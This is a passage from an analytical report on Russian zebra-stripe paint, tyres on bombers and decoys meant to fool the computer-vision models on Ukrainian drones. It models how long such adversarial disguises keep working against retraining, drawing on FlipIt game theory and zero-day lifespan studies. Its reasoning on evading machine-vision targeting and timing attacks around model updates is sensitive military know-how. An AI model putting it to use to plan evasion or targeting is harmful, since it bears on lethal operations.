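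The effect of the stripes also depends on distance. If they are 30 cm wide, the camera from the earlier example, with an image 640 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, captures each stripe at about 1.7 pixels wide from 100 m and at less than one pixel beyond roughly 170 m. The stripes then blur together and the truck looks plain grey. It still lacks the green that the model may rely on, but it no longer has a jumble of edges. A higher-resolution camera or a zoom lens would increase the distance at which this happens.

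### Doubts on both sides

The Russian channel Military Informant, which helped spread the story, was among the first to doubt that the paint would work. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) quotes its view that breaking up the silhouette was unlikely to affect current algorithms, although only practice would show. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article reprinted by Modern Ghana, attributes the same judgement to a Russian blogger, so the two reports appear to be citing one opinion.

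*В США впечатлились грузовиками-зебрами ВС РФ* (2026), from the Russian outlet Life.ru, was much more enthusiastic. It claims that The War Zone had judged the paint able to "blind" autonomous drones, but Newdick had written that its effectiveness remained to be seen.

Ukrainian sceptics pointed to the history of dazzle camouflage, which Britain introduced in 1917 to make it hard for German submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed through a periscope. Analysts cited in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* (2026) point out that it worked only for large ships at long range, and conclude that it makes practically no sense against machine vision, which works on quite different principles. They are right about the ships, but De Cubber and Humphreys claim that the model was never trained on striped trucks, which doesn't depend on whether stripes spoil a drone's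 estimate of speed.

The Ukrainian site Defense Express, quoted by both Vesti.bg and Aktuálně.cz, makes the stronger objection that the paint will do little to an operator who sees a striped KamAZ, except perhaps amuse or puzzle him. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike, but some experts believe the Hornet could find and hit targets by itself.

### How much does the operator matter?

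Newdick assumes that the paint is meant to stop the software from noticing the truck during the search, before any operator looks at it. A small calculation shows when that could help. Suppose the software flags a truck with probability *a*, the operator spots it unaided with probability *h*, and the two are independent. The chance that at least one of them notices the truck is

$$1-(1-a)(1-h)$$

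Suppose, using invented numbers, that the paint cuts *a* from 0.9 to 0.4. It also makes the truck easier for a person to see, so *h* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 for an operator watching one drone and from 0.3 to 0.5 for an operator watching several.

| Operator is watching | Plain truck noticed | Striped truck noticed |
|---|---|---|
| One drone | 98% | 94% |
| Several drones | 93% | 70% |

The stripes are nearly useless when every drone has its own operator. They start to matter when one person relies on software to search several video feeds, as the Hornet seems to allow. Defense Express's assessment could therefore hold for most of the drones flying in 2026 but not for the ones the paint was meant to confuse.

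The Russian blogger quoted by France 24 was referring to the last part of the flight, when the Hornet steers itself. The paint might even backfire at this stage, because black and white stripes would give a tracker that follows corners and contrasts many features to follow. There is no public information on whether the Hornet's tracker works this way.

### The camera might not see the paint

Branka Marijan, who studies military technology at the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras. If a drone mainly uses the thermal camera, she said, the stripes offer very little protection because they don't change how the truck looks in infrared. Nick Reynolds of RUSI (also quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, 2026) thought how well the stripes work would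 depend on how the drone combines the two cameras, the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature or is combined with thermal camouflage.

Marijan's point holds at night, when a warm engine stands out whatever colour the truck is painted. It is slightly overstated for a sunny day, because black paint absorbs more sunlight than white and gets warmer, so the stripes could show faintly in a thermal image. Newdick writes more cautiously that infrared sensors may have no trouble with the patterns, especially at longer wavelengths.

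If Ukraine was already hunting trucks with thermal cameras, the paint was useless from the start and had no shelf life. Switching to thermal cameras would also be an alternative to retraining, though it would require a model trained on thermal images.

### How long would retraining take?

Humphreys expected any particular paint job to work only briefly, though he did not say how many days it would last. Ukraine would need to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of vehicles in dazzle paint, and Russia could then change the paint, forcing Ukraine to retrain again. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology likewise told France 24 that Ukraine could update its algorithms after encountering enough of the trucks.

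How quickly engineers can collect enough images to retrain the model depends on how many trucks Russia paints. Suppose they want 3,000 varied frames and each striped truck supplies ten a day. Twenty trucks would supply them in 15 days and a hundred trucks in three. If noticing the paint, training, testing and delivery take another 30 days, as in the earlier timeline, the paint would protect each truck for 45 days if Russia painted twenty and 33 days if it painted a hundred. Painting five times as many trucks would therefore shorten the shelf life by about a quarter. Russia would gain most by keeping the stripes secret until it could paint hundreds of trucks at once, but pictures appeared online while the paint still looked like an experiment.

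Engineers also don't have to wait for images of real trucks, since Newdick notes that developers can train models quickly in a digital environment. For example, rendering two types of truck with ten stripe layouts, from 30 angles and in five kinds of light, would produce 3,000 images. Engineers would still need some real photographs to check the result. The Hornet's link may help provide them, because the drone sends back video until it hits something, and that video can be recorded and would show the striped trucks it passed.

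The new version could also turn the paint into a disadvantage. Newdick suggests that Ukraine could train drones to look for the patterns, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and any striped vehicle can be presumed hostile. The motoring editors at 24 Kanal made the same argument and said that Russia should carry on painting. If they are right, a striped truck becomes easier to find than a green one, and the crew has to repaint it quickly or leave it in a garage.

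Marijan warned that aggressive training on one pattern could make the system flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. Retraining on any known disguise carries this risk of false alarms. According to Vesti.bg, carmakers wrap prototypes in patterns similar to the trucks' stripes to hide new designs from competitors, although prototypes are presumably rare on the roads of occupied Ukraine.

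Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL in June that the Russians were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but he declined to discuss specifics. In July, The Economist reported that a spokesman acknowledged the Russian adaptation and said Ukraine was adapting faster. Brave1 exists to promote Ukrainian military technology, so its spokesman could be expected to say this. Neither statement confirms that a model trained on striped trucks exists or is in use on drones. Brave1's Dataroom started with aerial targets, not trucks, and the Hornet is an American product, so updating its model might depend on a company outside Brave1's control.

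### The tyres on Russian bombers

Russia had tried something similar on aircraft. A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95MS, a long-range bomber, with tyres on its wings and the top of its fuselage at Engels-2 air base. The tyres baffled observers at first. The War Zone suggested they were meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that find their target by comparing the camera's view with a stored image.

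In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave the example of tyres on a plane's wings in a discussion about AI models and data. She said they make the plane difficult for many computer vision models to identify from above. Newdick treats this as confirmation of his publication's theory. Moore was well placed to know, and her remark does support the idea that tyres can confuse a model. But she was speaking about computer vision models in general. She cited no missile that had missed and no test result, and the remark as quoted doesn't explain what Russia intended. Libertad Digital goes well beyond her remark when it reports that American officials confirmed that the tyres had confused Ukrainian cruise missiles.

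Moore spoke about 13 months after the tyres appeared and described the difficulty in the present tense, which could suggest that an improvised disguise can keep working for more than a year. This is weak evidence, though, because she may have been recalling something American engineers noticed in 2023, and Ukraine may have fixed the problem in its own weapons long before she spoke.

Parked bombers should be easier to retrain against than moving trucks, because satellites repeatedly photograph the same bases. A weapon that matches stored images needs only a newer picture, not retraining. But a ground crew can rearrange tyres in far less time than it takes to repaint a truck, and then the newer picture is out of date too. Newdick cites Moore's worry that programmers could spend inordinate amounts of time on computer vision and gain very little once a new pattern appears.

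### Was either of them an optimised attack?

No published evidence suggests that anyone optimised the tyres or the stripes against a model. Both look like improvised attacks. If they work, they do so by making the target unfamiliar to the model. The tyres were old and laid in rows. The two trucks had quite different designs, and an army with one good computed pattern would presumably have put versions of it on both.

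This isn't proof, because a designer who expected long viewing distances and careless painters might also choose broad, simple shapes, and the Hornet on the van's roof could in principle have given him a model to work with. Close photographs of several trucks would help to settle the question. If the stripes matched from truck to truck, down to where each one crosses a door or a wheel, the crews were probably following a carefully designed template. Stripes that varied freely would suggest that soldiers improvised them.

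If soldiers did improvise the stripes, a blind update probably wouldn't defeat them, and Ukraine would have to train on pictures of striped trucks.

### July to November 2026

The Economist's July article reported that some Russian drones now had dazzle patterns too, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptors to identify.

In August, Petro Andriushchenko, an adviser to Mariupol's Ukrainian authorities and head of a centre that studies the occupation, reported that Russian forces had started painting military trucks orange instead of blue. He didn't know whether they wanted to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones or had simply run out of blue paint. TSN's *Россияне начали красить военные грузовики в другой цвет* (2026) adds that nobody had confirmed a connection with drones. Andriushchenko compared the orange with blue, not stripes, so stripes may never have become common on the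 trucks he was following.

Obozrevatel's *Россияне начали красить военные машины в другой цвет* (2026) offers another explanation. Orange and blue are typical colours for road-building machines, tankers and municipal vehicles, so an orange military truck can blend into city traffic in Mariupol or Berdiansk. If that is the purpose, the paint could stay effective much longer than the stripes. A model can learn that striped trucks are military because civilians don't drive them, but if it learned the same about orange trucks, it would also mark road crews as targets. The paint would also slow down human operators, who would have to take time to check each truck. But the report of repainted trucks comes from one observer, who wasn't sure there was anything to explain.

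On 8 November, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reported that Russia was using mannequins at fake positions along roads in occupied territory. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) describes pickup trucks with uniformed dummies and mock machine guns, made to look like the mobile teams that shoot at drones. After Ukraine stepped up its attacks in May, including on the highway from Mariupol to Crimea, Russia had sent real teams to guard supply roads, but they hadn't protected the roads well enough.

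A dummy position is meant to attract drones, while the stripes on a truck are meant to make drones overlook it. Losing an old pickup and a few dummies to a Hornet that costs about $5,000 is probably a good trade, if the drone mistakes them for a real target. UNN found no reliable data on whether drones do. The Moscow Times's *Россия стала использовать фальшивые позиции с манекенами солдат* (2026) quotes Military Informant, the channel that had doubted the stripes in June, as writing that it was still hard to say how effective the mannequins were.

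UNN also relays Russian bloggers' reports that Ukraine now uses a Hornet-2 drone that can identify targets independently. The new drone probably carries a new model, and its makers had months to add striped trucks to the training images, but no one has confirmed that they did. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* (2026) linked the mannequins to the striped trucks in November, but its evidence on the stripes was still what De Cubber, Humphreys and Brave1 had told RFE/RL in June. No one has reported that Russia stopped painting the trucks, either. Photographs of striped trucks may have become rare because there are fewer such trucks, or because editors had already run the story.

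### What data would show the shelf life?

The brief shelf life of the stripes is therefore a prediction that nobody has checked in public. It is a sensible one, since retraining on a known disguise usually works, but the reporting contains neither a start date for wide use nor an end date. To measure it, somebody would need:

- dated counts of striped and plain trucks on the same roads
- the number of each that drones attacked and hit, with the type of drone and camera
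- the share of striped trucks that each model version detects in recorded video
- the dates on which new versions reached the drones, and how many drones carried them
- the dates on which Russian units changed or dropped the paint

Ukraine's armed forces probably hold most of the detection data, and Russian units know when they repainted. Outsiders have little more than footage of strikes, which would take a long time to show whether the paint works. If one truck in 20 on the supply roads wears stripes and the paint does nothing, about 6.5 of every 130 trucks hit should be striped. If the paint halves the risk, about 3.3 should be. Chance alone moves the first number up or down by about 2.5, so one month of strikes at May's rate couldn't separate the two. It would take roughly 320 located strikes, or two and a half months, to see a difference of two standard errors. If the stripes worked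 for only a month, they would fail before the count could show any effect.

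## Which side gains from a faster cycle?

Nobody has published how long the zebra stripes worked, so this section uses a timing model to estimate which side gains. The model is an illustration made for this report, not taken from a published study, and several of its inputs are guesses. It suggests that speed alone favours neither side. If both sides halve all their delays, a disguise works for the same share of the time, but both sides have to make changes twice as often.

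### How much of the time does a disguise work?

Suppose an attack works for a response time of *D* days and then fails. The trucks stay exposed for a gap of *G* days, until a working replacement covers them. The hiding side has a working attack for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{D}{D+G}$$

| Case | *D* (days) | *G* (days) | Share of time the attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21 | 14 | 60% |
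| Hunting side responds faster | 10 | 14 | 42% |
| Hiding side also keeps patterns ready | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Earlier timelines, improvised paint | 35 | 13 | 73% |
| Earlier timelines, optimised film | 35 | 42 | 45% |

The share drops below half when *D* is shorter than *G*. Halving both numbers in the paint row leaves the share at 73 percent, but the hiding side then repaints about 15 times a year instead of 8. Repainting 500 trucks takes 4,000 hours of labour each time, so the yearly work rises from about 30,000 hours to about 61,000.

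The four-day gap is the time 100 people need to paint 500 trucks with a design that is ready and tested. This estimate holds only if the hiding side knows at once when the old pattern has failed, which is unrealistic. An army could avoid the problem by repainting on a fixed schedule. If *D* is 10 days and every truck gets a new working pattern every 10 days, there is no gap, but about 40 people would have to paint for ten hours a day, all year.

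The formula makes slow methods look better than they are, because the hunting side's response time is counted from when the first disguised truck drives out. If fitting film to 500 trucks takes 20 days and the hunting side responds in 10, half the trucks get their film after it has stopped working. The average truck then gets 2.5 days of protection for 40 hours of labour. With a response time of 35 days, it gets 25 days. The hiding side could keep finished trucks off the road until all are ready, but it would have to do without them in the meantime.

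### Updates that arrive before the attack does

An optimised attack can also fail before anyone uses it. Suppose it takes *L* days to field, the hunting side releases a blind update every *U* days, and the attack survives each update with probability *s*. If the survivals are independent, the share of attacks that still work on arrival is about

$$s^{L/U}$$

If film takes 42 days to field and updates come every 14 days, a pattern has to survive three updates. At *s* = 0.39, the top of the range from the Gmail experiment, the share that survives is 0.39³, or 6 percent. To keep it above half, the hiding side would have to field the film within about 10 days or find patterns that survive each update about 79 percent of the time.

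The 6 percent is probably too low, because surviving one update is unlikely to be independent of surviving the next. For example, if 39 of 100 patterns exploit a weakness that every version shares, and the first update stops the other 61, those 39 still work after three updates or ten.

Something like this should happen when engineers retrain from a new random start on similar data, because the fourth version is then no more different from the first than the second was. A pattern built on the first version should have about the same chance against the second as against the fourth. It may fail against the second and work against the third, whereas under the formula a pattern that has failed once stays useless.

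Adding new footage in every update would lower the figure again, because the differences between versions would accumulate. Fine-tuning has the opposite effect. At the survival rate of 0.93 measured after a little extra training, 80 percent of patterns survive three updates even if the losses compound.

### Old drones in the mix

Blind updates only matter once drones carry them. The earlier fleet formula, written with fleet coverage *c*, gives the attack's average success against the drones in use as

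$$(1-c)+c\,s$$

relative to its success against the version it was built on. With *s* at 0.39, this falls below half only when more than 82 percent of drones have the new version. If *s* is above 0.5, it never does.

Drones still carrying older versions raise the 6 percent considerably. Suppose the factories switch to a new version on the day the hiding side extracts the weights, and again 14 and 28 days later, while the army holds the 26-day supply of drones assumed earlier. When the film reaches the trucks on day 42, about 20 percent of launched drones still carry the captured version, 14 percent carry the next, 24 percent the one after that and 42 percent the newest. The film fools 32 percent of launched drones if its losses compound with each switch, and 51 percent if the patterns that survive the first switch also survive the later ones.

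So the same film works 6, 32 or 51 percent of the time against the same three updates, depending on two things that outsiders don't know.

### Which numbers have evidence behind them?

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Response time *D* | 35 days, possibly 13 to 104 | Mostly assumed; a US Navy exercise supports the middle steps |
| Gap *G*, film | 42 days | Measured for computing and for wrapping one car; labour for a fleet assumed |
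| Gap *G*, paint | 13 days | Assumed |
| Update interval *U* | 14 days | Guess; no Ukrainian firm publishes a release schedule |
| Survival rate *s* | 0.28 to 0.93 | Measured on files and small images, never on painted trucks |
| Supply of drones *N* | 26 days | Forecast production and an invented stock |
| Chance that a new guess works | 1 in 4 | Invented |

The last row matters most for improvised paint. The 13-day gap assumes that the first guess works. If each guess works with probability *p*, the average gap without a captured drone is 9 + 12/*p* days, or 57 days if one guess in four works. With a response time of 35 days, the paint works only 38 percent of the time. For the paint to work more than half the time, about 46 percent of guesses would have to succeed. With a captured drone to test against, about one in seven is enough.

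### What does a repaint cost next to a retraining?

Retraining takes less labour than repainting unless many firms have to retrain. If five engineers spend ten hours a day on the update for the 12 days of the earlier timeline, they work about 625 hours, including 25 for labelling. At eight hours a truck, that is enough time to repaint 78 trucks.

The hunting side's work depends on how many models it retrains, and the hiding side's on how many trucks it paints. Painting 50 trucks would take Russia about 400 hours, less than the roughly 625 needed to retrain one model. Painting 500 would take about 4,000 hours, more than six times as long as one retraining. But if ten firms each retrained separately, they would spend about 6,250 hours between them, more than Russia would spend painting the 500 trucks.

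Speeding up delivery also takes a lot of labor. The army needs about 8,300 hours to update its stored drones by hand, twice as many as the repaint takes. This shortens the response time from 35 days to 22 and, with a 13-day gap, reduces the share of time the paint works from 73 to 63 percent.

Even a short-lived coat of paint looks well worth the labour for the hiding side if it halves a truck's risk of being hit, though nobody has shown that it does. If 1,000 trucks took all 130 of the hits on supply vehicles that the monitoring group Tochnyi located in May 2026, a disguise that halved the risk for 500 of them would save about one truck a day. If the disguise worked for 35 days, each truck saved would take about 110 hours of labour with paint and 550 with film. If it worked for only 10 days, each would take about 380 hours with paint and 1,900 with film.

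### A game of repeated takeover

Computer security researchers have studied a similar contest. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), written after attackers broke into companies and stayed there for months, describes a game in which two players compete for one resource, such as a password. Each player has a button that takes control of the resource and a light that flashes after a press only if the other player had control. Players earn points for time in control and lose points for each press, for example as many as one second of control earns. Neither player can see the other's presses, so the only way to find out who has control is to press again and lose more points.

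A player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of pressing. The simplest strategy is to press at fixed intervals after a random start. Suppose the faster player presses every *b* days and the slower one every *a* days. When the slower player presses, it keeps control for *b*/2 days on average until the faster player takes it back. If each press costs the slower player as much as *k* days of control, its score is

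$$\frac{b/2-k}{a}$$

If the faster player moves more often than every 2*k* days, the slower player's net gain is negative for any *a*, so the slower player does best to stop playing. Van Dijk and colleagues advise defenders to bring this about by reducing the resources each of their moves requires and then moving fast.

When neither player can improve its score by changing its interval, the player whose moves cost more scores zero. The other player controls the resource for a share 1 − *k*₁/(2*k*₂) of the time, where *k*₁ is the lower cost per move and *k*₂ the higher. With equal costs, each player has control half the time. If one player's moves cost a tenth as much as the other's, it has control 95 percent of the time.

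On the labour figures above, the hunting side would have control 92 percent of the time if one firm retrains its model (625 hours) and the hiding side paints 500 trucks (4,000 hours). If ten firms retrain separately, painting takes fewer hours than retraining, and the hiding side would have control 68 percent of the time. Both results assume that a day of control is worth as many hours of work to a Russian logistics officer as to a Ukrainian drone maker, which is probably untrue.

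The drop-out rule is more useful. Suppose that Russia values a truck and its crew at 1,000 hours of labour, an invented figure, and that a working disguise saves one truck and crew a day. Painting 500 trucks then takes labour worth four days of working disguise, and wrapping them in film takes labour worth 20 days. In *FlipIt*, Russia should give up on film if the hunting side moves more often than every 40 days, but on paint only if it moves more often than every 8 days.

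Several of the game's rules don't fit drones and trucks. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), a later study of the game, lists among the basic rules that a player can't control only part of the resource, but a fleet with old and new drones gives each side partial control. A press in the game also works immediately, whereas a model update takes weeks to reach most drones and a new coat of paint may not work at all.

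The largest difference is that the hunting side can see a repaint on video, but the hiding side can't see a new model version. If the hunting side responds to each new pattern instead of updating its model at random times, the pattern lasts for the whole response time, not half the interval between updates. The drop-out points for Russia are then 4 days for paint and 20 days for film. Researchers have also studied games in which only one player's moves are hidden. The game in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) has many targets and limited budgets, which is closer to a war with hundreds of trucks and too few painters, although there the attacker is the one who moves in secret.

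Van Dijk and colleagues also found that moving at regular intervals is risky against an opponent who can learn when the last move took place, because the opponent can move just after each one and keep control most of the time. If a firm shipped a new version on the first of every month, Russian engineers could work out the schedule from a few captured drones and finish each new film a few days after the release. Irregular releases would prevent this. When the intervals are random and exponentially distributed, the opponent does best to ignore what it learns and move at regular intervals.

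### How long do secret software flaws last?

Software attacks that stay secret can last for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, analysed more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw that has no public fix.

Exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after their flaws were first discovered. About a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. These estimates include exploits that were still secret when the study ended, so they avoid the bias that shortens most estimates of the drone cycle. If the risk of exposure were constant, a 6.9-year average would mean that a quarter lasted no more than 2.0 years and another quarter lasted more than 9.6. Those figures are close to the study's estimates, so age itself did little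 to raise an exploit's risk of exposure.

Once someone had found a usable flaw, the median time to develop a working exploit was 22 days. If each exploit lasted 6.9 years and took 22 days to replace, the hiding side's formula would give a share of 99 percent, compared with 73 percent for paint. Finding the flaw takes extra time, but even with a year of searching, the share would still be 87 percent.

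The two cases differ mainly in how soon the other side finds out about the attack. Hall (2017), in a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, notes that a cyberweapon works only while the flaw it exploits exists, and that many people think it works only once, because the target will fix the flaw after the first use. But the target has to detect the attack first, and a spy can read someone's email for months through a flaw the victim never notices. A truck driver can't use his stripes without showing them to any drone overhead, and the pilots who see them can send in a photograph for retraining without understanding the model.

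The enemy doesn't see a pattern that stays in a file, so it ages more like an unused exploit. Ablon and Bogart estimate that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile of flaws within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a talk about the same data, Ablon says that security patches ended most of the flaws that died, but that vendors also disabled some exploits when they revised code. The Intercept (2017) likewise mentions exploits that software upgrades made obsolete. Those revisions are the closest equivalent to a blind update.

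Ablon recommends that attackers keep several flaws in reserve for each piece of software, and plan around a specific one only for short-term operations. An army that designs patterns in advance would have the same reason to keep more than one. She cautions that her results apply only to similar collections of flaws, since the data came from a single private group.

A later RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, gives much shorter lifespans. To estimate costs for the Marine Corps, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues collected 233 public flaws and measured the time from the last major software release before each flaw's discovery to its patch. The median was 63 days for desktop software and 91 for phones, but 1,169 for home routers and similar equipment.

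Part of the difference from Ablon and Bogart comes from the data, which include only flaws that somebody found. The date of the last major release is also only a proxy for when a flaw first appeared, which may have been years earlier. The long life of router flaws is still instructive, because many routers, like drones in storage, run the software they left the factory with.

Tierney and colleagues also simulated how costs change when weapons expire faster. Their imaginary programme bought 20 cyberweapons a year for five years and had to keep at least five working at all times. Twenty a year was enough when each weapon lasted about as long as the flaws in the data, or until the next major software update. Minor updates came every 20 days on average for phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. When each weapon lasted only until the next minor update, the programme had to buy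 twice as many, and the highest estimated cost rose from about 375 million dollars to 625 million.

The same arithmetic applies to patterns on trucks. The number of working patterns equals the number introduced per day multiplied by the average number of days each one works. If the hunting side halves the shelf life, the hiding side has to introduce twice as many patterns per day to keep the same number working, and pay for the labour of painting each one.

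### The case that attacks expire before use

The argument that frequent updates defeat adversarial attacks doesn't require the hunting side to know about an attack, because even updates made without that knowledge change the model's weights. If the model is updated every two weeks, film that takes six weeks to field has to survive three updates. Retraining also takes less labour. Film for 500 trucks takes 20,000 hours, 32 times as much as one firm's retraining, and in *FlipIt* a side with that advantage would have control 98 percent of the time.

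The hunting side can also deliberately make its model versions differ. When this was done in the experiment on leaked models, at most 19 percent of patterns still worked for an attacker who had one other version. If that rate compounded over three updates, fewer than 1 in 100 patterns would still work.

The argument holds for a single pattern computed on one captured model, but it is weaker when attackers look for a pattern that fools many surrogate models at once, as in the Gmail experiment. With the 26-day supply, a fifth of drones would still carry the captured version on the day the film arrived, whatever changes the engineers had made since.

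This position depends on a survival rate well below 0.5 and on an army that gets new versions onto its drones quickly. There is some evidence for the low survival rate, but no public evidence for fast delivery in Ukraine.

### The case that replacement keeps pace

The hiding side has the advantage of moving first, and it can move again after each retraining. Euromaidan Press's *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) describes continuous adjustment in which neither side has a fixed advantage.

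In the model, preparation matters more than speed. If the hiding side designs and tests patterns in advance, the gap shrinks to the four days of painting, and that side stays ahead more than half the time unless the hunting side can respond in under four days. Responding that fast would mean noticing the paint, collecting pictures, retraining and delivering a new version in less time than the US Navy's underwater drones may need for the update alone. Old stencils also help the hiding side if models trained on newer disguises no longer recognize them.

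But the four days depend on having a pattern that works, not just a stock of untested designs. If the hunting side trains its models broadly enough that only one new design in ten fools them, the gap without a captured drone grows to 129 days (9 + 12/0.1). With a response time of 35 days, the hiding side would then be protected about a fifth of the time. Painting faster barely changes this, because nearly all of the 129 days are spent searching for a design that works.

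A red team could help the hunting side more than faster retraining would, because the hunting side needs no time to respond to a pattern it has already trained on. If the hiding side prepares ten patterns, the enemy may already have trained on seven of them.

### The case that unoptimised novelty is enough

The third view is that the contest over model versions hardly matters to a truck crew, because the crew doesn't need to know a model's weights to fool it. The paint only has to be missing from the training data, as the engineer Todd Humphreys argued about the zebra trucks. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) adds that vision models are often brittle because they rely on very specific features of an object.

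If that is right, most of the model above is unnecessary. Under blind updates *s* stays close to 1 for improvised paint, so the attack doesn't age before its first use. Film takes five times as much labour per truck, so if both last equally long, paint is the better use of labour when it removes more than a fifth as much risk as film does. RAND's radar reflectors, which nobody had optimised, also support this view.

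Paint that works because it is unfamiliar becomes less effective as the training set grows. In the benchmark of patches on people, broad training helped some defences a great deal against patches they had never seen. Stripes are unlike computed patches, though, so a drone maker would need its own collection of odd-looking trucks, which it could render in a few days. After that, a new coat of paint would work only if it was strange in a way the renderings hadn't covered.

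People also notice novel paint quickly, a drawback that a subtle computed pattern might avoid. If noticing takes one day instead of five, the response time falls from 35 days to 31, and the paint still works 70 percent of the time on the earlier figures. The loss is much larger if a pilot is watching the video.

New paint schemes might therefore keep fooling models after every update, yet save few trucks. That depends on what share of new disguises fool a model that hasn't trained on them, and on how fast that share falls as engineers train on more disguises. A drone maker could measure both in a week with a few hundred litres of paint and some old trucks.
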